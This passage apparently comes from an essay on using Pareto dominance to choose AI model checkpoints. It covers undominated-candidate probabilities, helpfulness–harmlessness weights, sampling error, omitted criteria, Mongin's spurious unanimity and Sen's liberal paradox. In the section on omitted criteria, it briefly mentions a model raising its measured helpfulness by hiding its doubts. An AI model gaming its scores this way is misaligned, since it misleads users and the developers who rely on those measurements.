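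Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give the general formula, which they describe as well known. With $n$ candidates and $k$ criteria, the probability that a given candidate is undominated is

$$p_{k,n} = \sum_{u=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{u-1} \frac{(-1)^{u-1}}{u^k}$$

This is hard to compute accurately because huge positive and negative terms nearly cancel. An equivalent formula avoids the problem:

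$$p_{1,n} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad p_{k,n} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} p_{k-1,u}$$

It extends the sorting argument. A candidate in place $u$ on one criterion only has to be undominated among the first $u$ candidates on the other criteria. Multiplying $p_{k,n}$ by $n$ gives the expected number of undominated candidates, here for $n = 1{,}000$:

| Criteria | Undominated candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
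| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

Jacobovic and Zuk prove that the share of candidates that are undominated changes from almost none to almost all when the number of criteria is close to the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the probability that a candidate is undominated tends to 0 if the number of criteria stays below that logarithm by a fixed proportion, and to 1 if it stays above it by a fixed proportion. For 1,000 candidates the logarithm is about 6.9, so a developer with ten criteria would need far more than 1,000 candidates before dominance excluded most of them.

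Coarse scores can weaken the test further. Suppose each of the 1,000 candidates either passes or fails on each of two criteria, with an independent one-half chance of passing each. About 250 will pass both, so no candidate can dominate them.

Real scores are not independent. Independent helpfulness and harmlessness scores would rank two responses in the same order half the time, but the reward models in *Which Preferences to Train On?* did so only 26.0% of the time. This conflict leaves more candidates undominated than the table shows. But versions of a model from the same training run may improve on several criteria together, which would leave fewer undominated.

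### Choosing among the remaining policies

Suppose a developer has saved six versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 90 |
| B | 62 | 86 |
| C | 60 | 84 |
| D | 74 | 78 |
| E | 78 | 58 |
| F | 80 | 60 |

The developer can discard C, which B dominates, and E, which F dominates, without deciding how much either criterion matters. Choosing among A, B, D and F requires a judgement about priorities.

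The developer can make that judgement by choosing weights, which means deciding how many points of harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. D is the best choice for any answer between 0.67 and 3, so a rough answer is often enough. Below 0.57 the best choice is A, between 0.57 and 0.67 it is B, and above 3 it is F. Because points on a scale are abstract, it may help to read conversations from D and F before deciding whether 6 points of helpfulness are worth 18 of harmlessness.

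The developer could instead set a minimum harmlessness score. With a minimum of 78, the developer would choose D. Raising it to 79 would mean choosing B, which is 12 points less helpful. It therefore helps to look at the undominated checkpoints before setting the minimum, because a slightly lower one might allow much more helpfulness.

Another option is to let users set the weights when they use the model. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single language model with the user's weights at the start of the prompt. Training maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, with a penalty if the model's average rewards are too far from the weights. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the target is an average reward of 0.7 on the first criterion and 0.3 on the second. He and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple game in which a fisherman can fish or gather wood. Their model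 stayed close to the requested proportions and on the Pareto front, while separate runs with nine fixed weights favoured one resource.

The penalty applies equally to rewards above and below the target. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a policy that averages 0.9 on both criteria is further from the target than one that averages 0.5 on both. The penalty can therefore favour a dominated policy, unless the developer scales the rewards so the model cannot exceed both targets at once.

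Users are also poorly placed to set the weight on harmlessness when the harm would fall on somebody else. A developer could set a minimum level of harmlessness and let users choose only among policies that meet it, or let users set the weights only on matters such as length and tone.

### The cost of fixing the weights in training

An admissible policy may suit very few of the people who use it. For the earlier borderline request, a full answer scores (1, 0), a refusal (0, 1) and a partial answer (0.6, 0.6). An assistant trained with equal weights and a tiny KL penalty gives the partial answer nearly every time. If half the users put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and the other half put 0.9 on harmlessness, each of them values that answer at 0.6. If the assistant instead chose its response after seeing each user's weights, everyone would get 0.9.

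Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a general version of this. He compares a model trained with fixed weights with a system that keeps the original model and selects the best response once it knows the user's weights. The selecting system has a strictly higher expected score under these assumptions:

- The original model can produce only finitely many responses to the prompt.
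- The KL penalty is small enough for the trained model to give the best response for the training weights almost every time.
- Some users have weights that favour a different response, and each of the two sets of weights has a single best response.
- The selector knows the user's weights and can choose any response that the original model could produce, however unlikely.

This result depends mostly on the last assumption. A selector that knows what the user wants and can choose any response will never do worse than a model that ignores the user's weights. But a real system has to sample responses before choosing one, and a response that the original model gives 1% of the time takes an average of 100 samples to appear. Gans accepts that training the preferences into the model can be better when sampling and selecting are too slow or expensive. He also proves that this kind of training never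 makes the model worse than the original if the objective is fixed and the reward is accurate. A single model that takes the user's weights as an input could avoid much of the loss without a separate selector.

Where selection is impossible, Gans recommends a larger KL penalty, so that the model concentrates less on one response. This doesn't always help. If the original model in the example gives each of the three responses a third of the time, staying close to it gives users an average of about 0.53, less than the 0.6 they get from the partial answer.

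### When sampling error looks like dominance

Developers estimate a policy's scores from a limited number of prompts, so one checkpoint can appear to dominate another by chance. Suppose two checkpoints are equally helpful and equally harmless, and the errors in the two tests are independent. Ignoring ties, each checkpoint has a one-in-four chance of scoring higher on both tests, so one would appear to strictly dominate the other in half of such comparisons.

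The same thing can happen when the checkpoints really differ. Suppose Larch would satisfy 80% of all helpfulness prompts and pass 90% of all harmlessness prompts, while Maple would satisfy 82% and pass 89%. Neither dominates the other. With 500 prompts per criterion, the measured difference in harmlessness has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, almost twice the true difference of 1 point. The approximate chances of a misleading result are:

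| Prompts per criterion | Maple appears to dominate (%) | Larch appears to dominate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

A developer can guard against this by claiming strict dominance only if the policy's lead on *each* criterion passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the policy has no real lead on at least one criterion, and it will pass the test for that criterion at most 5% of the time. So the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, even without correcting for testing two criteria.

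A developer who compares many checkpoints has to correct for chance, because some will appear to be on the Pareto front only because they got lucky scores. Retesting the finalists on new prompts removes this advantage. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint usually makes the comparisons more precise. Ordinary dominance is harder to establish than strict dominance, because it allows ties and no finite test can show that two scores are exactly equal. The developer therefore has to decide how small a possible loss must be to ignore it.

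### Omitted criteria

Even accurately measured dominance can mislead if the developer has left out an important criterion. For example, if Cedar is more honest than Birch, Birch no longer dominates Cedar once the developer includes honesty.

How much this matters depends on the size of Cedar's lead on honesty. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. Birch's leads of 10 and 20 points add up to 30, so if Cedar leads by 5 points on honesty, it has the larger weighted sum only if honesty has more than six times the weight of each of the other criteria. If Cedar leads by 40 points, equal weights on all three are enough. Almost any policy becomes undominated if we add a criterion on which it does best, so an objection that a criterion is missing should include which criterion it is and some evidence of how the two policies compare on it.

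Over-optimisation can make omitting a criterion more serious, because the policy may gain on the measured criteria at the expense of the missing one. For example, if annotators often prefer confident answers, a model could raise its measured helpfulness by hiding its doubts. A large lead on every measured criterion is therefore a good reason to test honesty separately before discarding the policy that scored lower.

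### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

When the criteria are people's judgements, everyone may prefer the same option for reasons that cannot all be right. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no moral authority. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

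Suppose that for each side, victory is worth 10, defeat is worth −20 and peace is worth 0. If each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects war to be worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, so both prefer it to peace. But a side should prefer war only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, and the two sides' chances cannot both be that high. At least one side is therefore making a mistake, and an observer can tell this without knowing who will win.

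The same problem can affect the comparisons used to train an assistant. Suppose a user asks whether to take a herbal supplement, and two annotators both prefer the response that says yes. One believes the supplement does nothing and sees no harm in it. The other believes it is a powerful drug whose benefits outweigh its risks. If they learned that it does nothing, the second annotator would change their mind and call it a waste of money, and if they learned that it is powerful, the first would change their mind and call it too dangerous. A reward model that satisfies the unanimity axiom must still score the response that says yes higher.

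Mongin's remedy is to consider people's reasons as well as their preferences. For an assistant, this could mean giving annotators the same checked facts before they compare responses, or asking them to explain their choices. If they still agree, their agreement is much better evidence. The problem also affects Critch's theorem, whose Pareto-optimal policies let Alice and Bob bet on the colour of a cake. It is smaller when a developer scores one policy for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompts, because both averages then use the same probabilities.

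Mongin's criticism also applies when people's beliefs don't conflict. People may all want a bridge built when none of them has considered how it would redirect trade, and a smoker may prefer to keep smoking although quitting would be better for them. He therefore distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from the principle that we should choose an option that gives everyone more *welfare*. He finds the second principle more plausible, though still open to dispute. An assistant's scores usually come from human preferences, so dominance on those scores is evidence about users' welfare only to the extent that people prefer the responses that are good for them.

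### Duties and rights

Some people reject dominance as a decisive test because they regard certain limits as duties or rights that a developer should respect even when breaking them would improve every score. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very weak form of individual liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. No rule for making social choices can work for all possible preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and also let each person decide at least one private matter.

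His best-known example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content, and two people known as Prude and Lewd:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. If each person may decide what he reads, nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it must rank above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. A column on Econlib explains that these three rankings form a cycle, so every option loses to another. If each person exercises his right, Lewd reads the book and Prude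 does not, although both would prefer the reverse.

One reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Prude then has no say over what Lewd reads, and the unanimous preference disappears. Another reply is to limit which preferences the rule has to handle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds that this second reply is not easy to combine with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom.

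The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any principle of fairness that matters apart from people's welfare must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off, and they count this against such principles. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) contrasts their view with Sen, who draws the opposite lesson.

A similar argument applies to assistants. Suppose two policies have the same average helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but one keeps users' secrets and the other sometimes reveals them. If keeping secrets has any value beyond its effect on the two scores, the developer should prefer the first policy. The developer should still prefer it if the second policy improves by a tiny amount on both scores, even though the first is then strictly dominated. Those who side with Sen would conclude that dominance on these scores does not settle which policy is better,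 while those who side with Kaplow and Shavell would doubt that keeping secrets has any value apart from its effects on people.

A developer who accepts a duty of secrecy can remove every policy that breaks it and look for dominance only among the rest. This handles the duty better than a weighted sum with a secrecy score, in which a large enough gain in helpfulness could outweigh a betrayal. Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out such a limit, because the developer has rejected its assumption that a policy with higher average scores is always better. But the limit may exclude policies that score higher on both criteria, and the developer can estimate the loss by comparing them with the best permitted policy. If an excluded policy leads by 1 point on both criteria, the loss is small, but a lead of 30 points would give the developer reason to check whether the limit also forbids harmless answers.
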